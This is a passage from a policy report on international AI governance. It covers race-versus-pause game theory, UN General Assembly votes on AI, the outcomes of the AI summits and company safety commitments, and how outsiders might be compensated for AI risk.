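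MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the plan to the wartime alliance between Britain and the Soviet Union, which were deeply hostile to each other but cooperated against a common danger. It argues that deterrence will fail because some powerful actors will always believe they can win the race, so a coalition must make superintelligence impossible to build. This is a fair criticism of the penalties in the middle-power treaty. It applies less to the treaty's export controls, which would slow a developer whatever it believed.

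Enforcement should be easier for the superpowers than for middle powers. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI would probably be worried enough to punish others. Middle powers give up much less AI of their own, so their signatures are weaker evidence of what they would do in a crisis. The paper also warns that a deal between the United States and China would be harder to extend if fewer countries sided clearly with either. That change would hurt MIRI's plan but might help a coalition of countries that want to act independently.

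Scher and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that neither superpower's government was concerned enough to agree to a halt, and they propose starting with smaller steps such as transparency. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a milder plan, also based on a deal between the superpowers, in which companies in several countries would approach superintelligence slowly, over perhaps a decade. Other countries can argue for either plan, but both require the superpowers' agreement.

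### When self-interest favours a pause

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when a moratorium would serve a superpower's own interests. In their model, two states each choose to race or pause. A state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its AI, which would harm both states equally. A state that pauses and wins avoids this risk, but pausing lowers its chance of winning. The 15 per cent figure is based on surveys in which 38 to 51 per cent of researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome.

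A safe win is worth 1 to a state, and a catastrophe costs it C. Take two equally capable states, and suppose that the loser of a safe race gets nothing. If both pause, each wins half the time and expects 0.5. With low uncertainty about the technology, a state that races against a pausing rival wins 82 per cent of the time, so it expects

0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C).

This is more than 0.5 only if C is below about 1.6, and in that range both states race. If the rival is already racing, pausing is the better choice only when C is above about 8.9. A government that thinks a catastrophe is more than about nine times as bad as victory is good should pause whatever its rival does. Between the two values, each state prefers to do what the other does, so trust and inspections matter most there.

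A pause is easier when winning is worth less relative to losing. If the loser keeps 30 per cent of the value of a win, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. When one state is well ahead, in some cases it pauses while the weaker state races to overtake it.

The result depends heavily on how the model defines a pause. A state that pauses while its rival races still has an 18 per cent chance of winning safely, so a pause in the model is slower, safer development. Under a real moratorium, a state that stopped would have almost no chance of winning. The danger would then be 15 per cent whether it raced or stopped, so it would race, as in the first section's model. The result also assumes only two players who each choose once, and Roussel and colleagues expect that more players would make a stable pause harder.

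The proposal argues that governments increasingly fear losing control, and cites President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety and the new government safety institutes. This evidence is out of date for the United States, because President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

An outside coalition could make a pause more attractive by penalising any state that raced. If C is 4, in the range where the outcome depends on trust, a penalty worth 13 per cent of the value of a safe win would make pausing the better choice even if the rival raced. For a government that values victory at $1 trillion, the penalty would be about $130 billion, which a large coalition could plausibly impose. If the government expects victory to bring lasting dominance and values it at ten years of national output, the penalty would have to exceed a year's output, and no embargo by middle powers could cost the United States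 or China that much.

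## Majorities in the UN General Assembly

Almost every country already belongs to the UN General Assembly, whereas a treaty coalition has to recruit its members one by one. Each of the Assembly's 193 members has one vote, so the non-developer states have 191 votes and could outvote the United States and China on any AI resolution. However, the UN Charter limits what winning such a vote would achieve.

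### What the Charter lets a majority do

The Assembly can discuss nearly any subject and recommend what governments should do about it, but governments have no legal duty to comply. Only the Security Council can order states to act, and the United States and China can each veto its decisions. If the Assembly voted 191 to 2 for a limit on training runs, American and Chinese developers could legally carry on as before.

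A majority has more power over the UN itself. It can create permanent bodies, fund them from members' compulsory contributions, and ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion on a legal question. It can also open negotiations on a treaty, as it did for the Ban Treaty, though a treaty binds only the states that join.

Most decisions pass if more states vote for them than against, and abstentions do not count. The budget and some other important questions need a two-thirds majority. A draft on AI that won by 79 votes to 57 in November 2026 had 58 per cent support, too little to approve spending. The developer states also have financial influence, because together they are responsible for about 42 per cent of contributions to the UN's regular budget, and the United States often pays late.

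### Three resolutions without a vote

In March 2024 the Assembly adopted its first general resolution on AI, which the United States had proposed. More than 120 other countries co-sponsored or backed it, according to UN DESA's *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*. The American representative spoke of "existential challenges" and said the world must "govern this technology rather than have it govern us", according to the UN's *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*.

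China proposed the next resolution, on helping developing countries build their own AI skills and infrastructure, and the Assembly adopted it that July. It had over 140 sponsors and American support, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. In August 2025 the Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations. All three resolutions passed without a vote, which means no country objected strongly enough to ask for one.

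| Date | Subject | Led by | For–against–abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Safe AI for development | United States | No vote |
| July 2024 | Building AI capacity | China | No vote |
| December 2024 | Autonomous weapons | Austria | 166–3–15 |
| August 2025 | Creating the panel and the Dialogue | Spain, Costa Rica | No vote |
| December 2025 | Autonomous weapons | Austria | 164–6–7 |
| December 2025 | AI in nuclear command | Mexico | 118–9–44 |
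| February 2026 | Appointing the panel | Secretary-General | 117–2–2 |
| November 2026 (committee) | The panel, the Dialogue and development | Russia | 79–57–47 |

The three texts that passed without a vote contain very little about catastrophic risk. None of them mentions losing control of an AI system, and all three exclude military uses. The American text, the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), covers danger in the most detail. Its list of risks includes discrimination, wider digital divides and damage to reliable information, and ends with accidents and "compound threats from malicious actors". It encourages governments to promote testing before AI systems are deployed, but only "where appropriate" and in line with national priorities. Its strongest request is that states stop using AI systems that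 cannot comply with human rights law, and a developer could honour that request while still training a model it did not know how to control.

The Chinese-sponsored UN General Assembly resolution *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) mentions risks four times and developing countries 17 times. It asks richer countries to provide training, finance and technology "on mutually agreed terms", so it obliges no country to provide anything, even on access to AI. China and the United States could both support these resolutions because neither had to change its plans.

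### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets the rules for the two new bodies. The panel's 40 experts serve for three years in a personal capacity. Each year they must summarise existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts in a report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". They therefore cannot tell governments to limit training runs, though they can report that a danger is growing.

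The Dialogue lasts at most two days a year. Safe AI is one of its seven topics, which also include human rights, open-source models and gaps in capacity. The Dialogue ends with a summary by its two chairs, so governments do not have to agree on anything. The Assembly has the power to fund the institutions it creates, but it told the Secretary-General to support both bodies from existing resources and invited voluntary donations.

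The panel could still affect risk-taking by giving governments better evidence of the danger. A developer state might trust an international panel more than a campaign group or a rival's scientists. But the panel has no right to inspect unreleased models or see companies' internal test results, so its reports will depend heavily on what developers choose to publish.

Governments could go further in 2027, when the chairs of the second Dialogue, in New York, must consult them to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement on technology, in which the Assembly may revise the mandates of the panel and the Dialogue. Countries worried about catastrophe could try to make preventing it a priority, or ask for the panel to have access to companies' safety tests. The American government would probably oppose both.

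### American opposition in February 2026

The United States had let the 2025 resolution pass, but in February 2026 it demanded a vote on the list of panel members. It called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the UN not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against it (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*). Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine did so because, it said, the Russian nominee had close links to Russian state institutions, including a large bank.

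America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to the Inquirer. The vote shows that a majority can set up a body against the wishes of a developer state. The United States could not keep Americans off the panel, which has two, according to IISD's *UN Secretary General proposes experts to serve on scientific panel on AI*. But 72 of the 193 members did not vote, and those in favour were agreeing only to receive an annual report.

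### The split of November 2026

Nine months later Russia brought a draft to the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions and includes every member state. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant. The draft expressed support for the panel and the Dialogue after their first year. According to the Russian news agency RAPSI, it also affirmed that the UN should have a central role in discussing AI, and called for technology transfer, stronger "digital sovereignty" and a smaller digital divide. Like the earlier texts, it left out military AI.

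The committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to a UN press release cited in EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Both Russian reports give 42 abstentions, but the UN figure fits the other votes at that meeting better. It means that 183 countries took part, the same number as in a vote on sand and dust storms, whereas 42 abstentions would mean 178. The committee's approval is not final, and the full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December.

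The objections had little to do with whether AI was dangerous. The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said other governments had complained during the talks that the draft put too much emphasis on open-source AI. He said Russia had removed the most contentious passages. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the draft was an attempt to influence the review of the UN's digital policy before proper discussions had begun. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. Some of these governments may also have been reluctant to support any Russian text while Russia was at war with Ukraine.

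There are only two developer states, so at least 55 of the 57 votes against came from outsiders. If all 27 EU members voted as Ireland's statement suggests, they and the other opponents named in EconoTimes' report make up 36 of the 57. These include Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies supply the chip industry, and the entire EU, the only market with binding safety rules for frontier models. The outsiders with the most leverage over developers were therefore mostly on the losing side.

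Many countries in the majority want a larger share of AI. In the 2025 debate, Iraq spoke for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, and asked for "robust capacity-building" and a full part in shaping the rules, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. China later urged the scientific panel to make capacity-building a "core issue". In November, Cuba said developing countries needed a meaningful role in creating AI as well as governing it. Chumakov accused the opponents of resisting concern about the concentration of AI in a few companies and states. A government that shares that concern could want more countries to train powerful models, which might increase the danger.

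Countries that want access to AI can also want it to be safe. A health ministry that hopes to use AI in its clinics has good reason to want reliable models, and poor countries would have few resources to cope with an AI-assisted epidemic. The bloc also does not always vote together. Mexico backed the Russian draft but asked members to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the panel and the Dialogue. Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no secure funding to attend the next Dialogue. A draft that paid for their attendance and also called on developers to report serious incidents might attract some of the 47 countries that abstained, as well as some European countries.

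### Autonomous weapons and nuclear command

The Assembly has produced larger majorities on military AI. Since 2023 it has repeatedly voted for more work to address a specific danger, weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, a report by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, describes one such vote. In December 2024 only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. A year later the United States, Israel and Burundi joined them. China abstained both times.

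These votes have not yet produced a treaty. Most of the negotiation takes place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which decides by consensus. *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres urged the convention's members to negotiate a binding agreement with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed starting those negotiations. After a week, members agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (Associated Press, 2026). Campaigners blamed Russia and the United States for weakening the text.

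Supporters of a treaty could take it to the Assembly, where neither country has a veto. They would probably get a text within a few years, as opponents of nuclear weapons did. The treaty's supporters have stayed in Geneva partly because the countries that build the most advanced autonomous weapons take part there, and a treaty without those countries would restrict few of the weapons.

In December 2025 the Assembly also passed a resolution on the risks of using AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons. The United States and Russia voted against it. Yet in November 2024 President Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The US administration changed between the agreement and the vote, so the two positions are not strictly comparable. Still, a great power may accept a limit in a deal with its rival that it would refuse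 from the Assembly.

### Asking the World Court

In December 1994 the Assembly asked the World Court whether international law ever permitted the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The request passed by 78 votes to 43, with 38 abstentions. It had 64 per cent of the votes cast for or against, which shows that such a request does not need a two-thirds majority. A majority about the size of the one in November 2026 could therefore send the Court a question about AI.

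The Court answered in July 1996. By 11 votes to 3, it found no complete ban on nuclear weapons in international law. It split 7–7 on the central question, and its president used his casting vote in favour of the opinion that using nuclear weapons would "generally" violate the laws of war, but that the Court could not say whether this held when a state's survival was at stake. All the judges agreed that states must negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament and conclude those negotiations.

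The nuclear powers kept their weapons, but the last finding strengthened the duty to negotiate in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 nuclear bombs, sued the nuclear-armed states for failing to fulfil that duty. Only the cases against Britain, India and Pakistan could proceed, because the other states did not accept the Court's jurisdiction. The Court dismissed those three cases in 2016 without deciding whether the countries had broken the law.

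The 1996 opinion also recognised a general duty on states to ensure that activities under their control respect the environment of other countries. In July 2025, in an opinion on climate change that the Assembly had requested, the Court set out such a duty in more detail. States must take reasonable care to prevent significant harm to the climate, including by regulating private companies. The Assembly could ask whether a state has a similar duty to stop AI developers on its territory from endangering people abroad.

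In a favourable advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice would find that the United States and China have a duty to other countries to take some care in regulating their AI developers. Lawyers could cite the opinion in national courts, and a government could use it to defend restricting trade with a country that regulated its developers carelessly. But neither the United States nor China accepts the Court's general jurisdiction, so other countries could not easily sue them if they ignored the opinion. The Court might instead find that the law on environmental harm does not extend to AI, and developers could then cite the opinion in their own defence.

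The Court would also be slow to answer. It took 19 months to give its opinion on nuclear weapons and 28 months on climate change. If the Assembly asked about AI in January 2027, it could expect a reply between the summer of 2028 and the spring of 2029.

### Deadlines for an agreement

In September 2025, as leaders gathered for the Assembly's annual debate, more than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations issued the Global Call for AI Red Lines. The signatories included ten Nobel laureates and some staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Global Call asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do, with strong means of enforcement. It suggested examples, such as controlling nuclear weapons or copying itself without permission, but left the final list to governments. With weeks left before the deadline, governments have reached no such agreement.

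On 23 November 2026, Guterres called for a global framework within a year to manage AI risks, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. His proposal went well beyond the mandates of the scientific panel and the Dialogue. But he leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the plan for nearly all of that year. Guterres had also wanted a binding agreement on autonomous weapons by 2026, but the Geneva talks missed that deadline two days before he called for the AI framework. In September 2025, the White House's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States rejected any centralised control of AI by international bodies.

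### Whether votes become law

Some Assembly recommendations have later become rules. In 1963 the Assembly unanimously adopted principles for the use of outer space, and four years later the Outer Space Treaty made most of them binding. But the United States and the Soviet Union had already agreed to the principles before the vote, so it only recorded their consent.

Fishing provides a better example of a vote that helped change behaviour. In 1991 the Assembly called for fishing with huge drifting nets on the high seas, which also killed dolphins, turtles and seabirds, to stop by the end of 1992. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan mostly withdrew their large driftnet fleets. The recommendation had no legal force, but the United States was ready to ban imports of fish from countries that ignored it. With AI, the United States would be a target of the pressure, so the EU or a coalition of other importers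 would have to make the threat.

Split votes have achieved less. In 2005 the Assembly voted 84 to 34, with 37 abstentions, to call on governments to prohibit all human cloning. Britain, which allowed scientists to clone embryos for medical research, voted against and said its policy would not change.

The World Court gave a legal reason for this weakness in 1996. It said Assembly resolutions can sometimes be evidence that states accept a rule as law. Since 1961, the Assembly had passed a long series of resolutions condemning the use of nuclear weapons as illegal, but the Court held that these did not establish a ban because so many countries had voted against them or abstained. Repeating a vote like the one in November 2026 would therefore do little to create a legal duty for AI developers. A unanimous resolution would count for more, but the United States and China would have to support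 it, and the AI texts they have both supported so far do not limit what developers may build.

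## AI summits and the refusal to endorse

Since 2023, governments have discussed frontier AI at four large summits outside the UN, which developers also attended. Britain, South Korea, France and India hosted them, so none took place in a developer state. Hosts want many signatures on their declarations, and companies want to look responsible in front of governments that may regulate them or buy from them. In principle, a host could invite only companies that accept outside testing, and an attending government could refuse to sign a declaration that left out catastrophic risk.

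A government gives up almost nothing by withholding its signature, so a refusal easily passes the sender's test from the first section. But one refusal can't block a summit declaration, because the host can publish it with the signatures it has. Whether a refusal passes the target's test depends on how much a developer values approval.

### What approval is worth to a developer

Approval could bring a developer customers, because governments buy AI and influence what hospitals and schools buy. In early 2025 Australia and Taiwan banned products of the Chinese developer DeepSeek from government devices, and Italy blocked its app. But these were orders, prompted by worries about data security. Refusing to sign a summit declaration would not stop any agency from buying ChatGPT.

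There is better evidence that criticism could affect recruitment. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and some resigned. Google did not renew the contract. However, those employees were judging their own employer, and a foreign government's criticism would affect recruitment only if researchers found it convincing.

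Investors seem to care less. Anthropic's share sale was heavily oversubscribed only two months after the European Commission had threatened to recall models.

Developers probably value approval most when it spares them regulation. In March 2025 OpenAI proposed that the US government shield companies from state AI laws if they worked voluntarily with a federal body. Only the federal government could grant that exemption. A middle power can offer a similar exemption within its own borders, but it would give up a law in exchange for a promise it cannot enforce.

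### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

| Summit | Signatories of the main text | United States | China | Most serious danger in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed | "Catastrophic" harm |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Signed | Did not sign | A "broad range of risks" |
| Paris, February 2025 | 61 countries | Refused | Signed | Risks to reliable information |
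| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | Signed | Signed | None |

Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, wanted his country to become the home of global AI safety regulation. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), governments recognised that misuse or loss of control of the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They said frontier developers had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but asked them only to be open, as far as the context allowed, about their plans for managing dangerous capabilities.

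Britain got a more definite result from the companies. Its technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading developers to publish their safety policies, and several, including OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind, did so a few days before the summit. Complying took little effort, and refusing just before a summit on AI safety would have been embarrassing.

South Korea, which hoped to become one of the world's top three AI powers, broadened the agenda. In the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), leaders called safety, innovation and inclusivity "inter-related goals" and supported the creation of AI safety institutes. According to *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024), ministers from a larger group adopted a separate statement the next day. They agreed to work on thresholds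 for severe risks. China attended but did not sign that statement either.

By the time of the Paris summit, the main subject was investment. Just before it opened, President Macron announced €109 billion of planned spending on AI in France. The summit statement's priorities included AI that was "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", according to Reuters' *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration*. The statement acknowledged the earlier summits' work on safety but did not repeat their warning about catastrophe. The United States, a developer state that wanted less regulation, still declined to sign. Vice President JD Vance told delegates that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry", the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reported.

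The New Delhi declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "risk" or "safety". Its signatories recognise the importance of security and of "industry-led voluntary measures", and most of the rest is about access to AI, skills and economic growth. The United States signed, although Michael Kratsios repeated at the summit that the country rejected global governance of AI. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) describes the event as more of a trade show than a policy conference.

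India obtained much of what it wanted. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the country's electronics minister expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology within two years. Companies including leading frontier developers also promised to publish anonymised data on how people use AI and to test their models better in languages that developers have neglected. India had some bargaining power over these companies, since Anthropic had just called the country its second-largest market. It used that power to get commitments that were useful to India and easy for the developers to make. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, complained that delegates had discussed loss of control in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever" but left it out of the official outcome.

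Other governments had time to object. EU governments received a draft, the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), on 10 February, eleven days before India published the final version, and the paragraph on security is identical in both. India evidently cared about signatures, since it delayed the declaration by a day to gain more, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure trustworthy robust AI* (2026). All 27 EU members signed, and they make up 30 per cent of the countries on the list. If they had jointly insisted on a sentence about loss of control, India could not easily have ignored them, but it might then have lost the United States' signature.

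The American refusal at Paris may have helped produce a text that the United States could accept a year later. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, took the American signature as a sign that the declaration was "AI-industry approved". India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, had called at Paris for "governance and standards" to manage AI's risks, according to The Wire's *Paris AI summit India urges global standards*, but the declaration from his summit set none. American pressure is only one possible reason, since India also wanted investment from American companies and joined Pax Silica during the summit.

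### Britain's refusal at Paris

Britain also declined to sign the Paris statement, for a reason closer to one that a worried country outside the frontier race might give. A government spokesperson said the text did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security", The Standard reported. Britain also had concerns about the text's treatment of global governance. Three days later, it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and focused it more on crime and national security.

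Britain's refusal to sign is the nearest example at the four summits of a non-developer state publicly rejecting a text because it was too weak on risk, but it is not a clear one. Britain did not say which danger it wanted the statement to cover or what wording it would have signed. It refused alongside the United States, whose objection was nearly the opposite, and it had good reason to stay on friendly terms with the new American administration. France published the statement without either country's signature.

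The refusal also drew criticism that Britain may not have expected. *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025), from the fact-checking charity Full Fact, treated it as a retreat from Britain's leading role in AI safety. The public can't easily tell whether a government refused because it found the text too weak or too strict. To make its reason clear, a government that refuses over catastrophic risk would have to publish the sentence it wants, preferably before the summit, while the host can still add it.

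An unexplained absence is even harder to interpret. Nigeria and Turkey joined the Bletchley declaration but are not on the New Delhi list, which could reflect a protest, a missed deadline or a lack of interest.

### What became of the Seoul commitments

The companies made a stronger promise at Seoul than the governments did. Sixteen of them, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI, China's Zhipu AI and the UAE's G42, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to define the level of severe risk it would consider intolerable, to explain how it would keep its models below that level, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not do so. The companies also agreed to publish their safety frameworks by the Paris summit, nine months later.

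By the end of 2025, the evaluation group METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks. Ten were among the original sixteen signatories, and the other two were Nvidia and the start-up Magic. Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs in 2023, and Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the Seoul summit. The other seven of the ten published after the summit. Five of them, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, G42 and xAI, did so in the first days of February 2025, as the deadline arrived.

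The timing is good evidence that the summit caused at least some companies to publish frameworks. They had a specific task and a deadline, and journalists could easily check who had finished. But ten months after the deadline, six of the sixteen still had no framework on METR's list, and nobody penalised them. Later frameworks are little evidence of the Seoul summit's effect, because California law now requires companies to publish them.

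The summit had less influence over what the frameworks contained. xAI published only a draft, promised a final version within three months and took six. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic went further in February 2026 and dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally if its safety measures fell behind, arguing that stopping alone would do little good while competitors carried on. This is the same reasoning as in the race model from the first section. It undermines the most important promise made at Seoul, because a company that will stop only if its rivals stop has not agreed to an absolute limit.

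The commitments did give outsiders a standard to hold a company to. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but took weeks to publish a safety report. That August, 60 British politicians accused it of breaking its Seoul promise to be open about its testing. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments. The politicians could embarrass the company but had no means of delaying its next model.

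### The Paris Call of November 2026

On 21 September 2026, leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI. France had not signed, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. Seven weeks later, Macron held his own meeting of about 50 participants, which produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

The first list of signatories, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), has six countries (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. A list published the next day in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but leaves out the Japanese company Sakana AI.

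The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions anyway. The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth.

The Paris Call returns to dangers that the New Delhi declaration left out, including cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build in ways of shutting a model down, "including during training and internal use". The mention of internal use matters because the EU's AI Act may not cover a model that a company uses only internally. The Élysée's version, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), also adds "verification" to the urgent tasks listed in the Canadian text, which are transparency, incident reporting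 and risk management.

The promises on testing and incidents are looser. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and only in line with "existing practices and arrangements", so a company that allows little outside testing today could claim to comply without allowing more. The signatories recognise the value of sharing timely information on serious incidents and will explore whether a new cooperation mechanism would help. They also commit to obey safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, which requires little of a developer whose home government has set none.

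The Paris Call sets no deadlines and no common limit on risk. The Seoul commitments had a deadline, which changed what companies did more visibly than any other feature. The Paris Call also gives companies no reason to fear staying out. Its government signatories could have agreed to buy AI only from developers that signed and accepted outside tests, which would have tied their approval to sales.

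Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. It could reserve the main stage for developers that have let independent testers examine their newest model. This condition is easy to check and would cost Switzerland much less than a trade restriction. But developers that disliked the condition could stay away, and a host that wanted famous guests might drop it to get them to attend.

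## Paying outsiders for the risk: benefit sharing

The summit texts asked developers to limit the danger they create, but countries that share the danger could also ask for payment. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, a 2023 plan for a joint international laboratory, argues that states left out of the race would probably suffer some of the greatest damage from dangerous AI. The consortium would give its members a share of the gains. Such proposals are usually called benefit sharing, which means transferring money, computing power, model access or other gains from AI to countries that did not develop it. The term covers three kinds of deal, only one of which pays countries for risk.

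### Compensation, abstention payments and aid

Compensation goes to everyone a developer endangers, and the amount depends on how much danger the developer adds. A payment for staying out of the race goes only to countries that could enter it or help others enter it, so it might be large for France and nothing for Malawi. Aid goes to countries in need, and the donor decides how much to give. A donor that confuses the three can present aid it would have given anyway as compensation for risk.

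The deals also affect developers differently. Compensation gives a developer a reason to be careful only if the bill rises with the risk. A fixed bill of $5 billion gives it no reason to test a model, but if testing cuts the bill to $1 billion, it will pay for any testing that costs less than $4 billion. An abstention payment reduces the number of rivals, which may let the developer slow down, while aid doesn't change its decisions.

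Courts usually award compensation after the harm, which would be too late for an AI catastrophe. In the first section's example, the loss was $100 trillion. Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion when it went public, so selling the whole company at that price would cover less than 2 per cent of the loss, and its shares would almost certainly be worth less after a catastrophe it had caused. If the catastrophe killed everyone, there would also be nobody left to sue. The threat of having to pay full compensation is therefore a weak deterrent for a company that could never afford it.

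Governments have underpaid for much smaller harms. In 1986 the United States provided a $150 million fund to compensate Marshall Islanders for its nuclear tests. A tribunal later awarded them more than $2 billion, but the fund ran out and most of the awards remain unpaid.

Paying beforehand also differs from showing that the winners could pay. In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed that a policy is an improvement if those who gain could compensate those who lose and still come out ahead. Their test does not require anyone to pay. Suppose a risky step brings a developer and its home state $300 billion and imposes an expected loss of $200 billion on other countries. The step passes the test, but those countries bear the expected loss unless the winners compensate them.

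### The price of a risk to one country

Economists price small risks of death with the "value of a statistical life". If 1,000 people would each accept $200 to bear an extra one-in-1,000 chance of dying, they would together accept $200,000 for one expected death, so the value of a statistical life in that group is $200,000. The value rises with income. American government departments use more than $13 million. For poorer countries without their own studies, economists sometimes use about 100 times average income.

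Take a country a little smaller than Kenya, with 50 million people and a GDP of $100 billion, or $2,000 a head. One hundred times average income is $200,000. For a catastrophe that would kill everyone in the country, the price is

population × value of a statistical life × added probability of catastrophe,

or $10 trillion multiplied by the probability.

| Added probability | Price | Share of one year's GDP |
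|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $10 million | 0.01% |
| 1 in 100,000 | $100 million | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 billion | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10 billion | 10% |
| 1 in 100 | $100 billion | 100% |

The largest fund under discussion at the UN would have $3 billion for all poor countries together. Divided equally among the 92 states the UN counts as vulnerable, it would give each about $33 million. That would compensate the example country for an added risk of about three in a million.

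The non-developer states have a combined GDP of roughly $70 trillion. At the same ratio, a one-in-1,000 risk to all of them would cost $7 trillion, four times what Anthropic was worth. A step that brought its developer $300 billion would bring in enough to compensate them only if it added a risk of less than about one in 23,000. Outsiders would also gain from better AI, and fair compensation would subtract those gains, which could be large if Forethought is right that most of the value of a general-purpose technology goes to people other than its makers.

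Nobody can measure the probability nearly this precisely, and people also disagree about the price of a life. Basing it on average income values a Kenyan's life below an American's. At the American figure of $13 million a life, the price of a one-in-1,000 risk to the example country would be $650 billion, or six and a half times its GDP, instead of $10 billion.

The method may fail altogether for human extinction. It multiplies the payment people accept for small, separate risks, but people demand disproportionately more as a risk grows, and most would not accept certain death for any sum. Someone who takes dangerous work for higher pay can also expect the money to help their family if they die, but in an extinction the family dies too. The calculation also leaves out everyone who would have been born later, and a government that took the payment would be accepting the risk for children who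 had no say.

### Indonesia's virus samples

Indonesia once used the shared danger of bird flu to demand benefits from an industry it did not have. For 50 years countries had sent influenza samples free to the World Health Organization (WHO), which made them available to drug companies. By 2006 the H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed more people in Indonesia than anywhere else. An Australian company then developed a vaccine from a strain Indonesia had supplied. WHO also acknowledged that applicants had sought patents on modified samples without the providing countries' consent, according to *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy* (Fidler, 2008). Indonesia objected that poor countries gave away viruses but could not afford the vaccines made from them.

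WHO received no Indonesian samples after the end of 2006, according to CIDRAP News' *System for global pandemic vaccine development challenged* (2007). Indonesia says it decided in January 2007 to stop sending them. It announced the halt in February, along with a deal for the American company Baxter to develop a vaccine from the strains and help Indonesia manufacture it (Time's *A New Flu Fight*).

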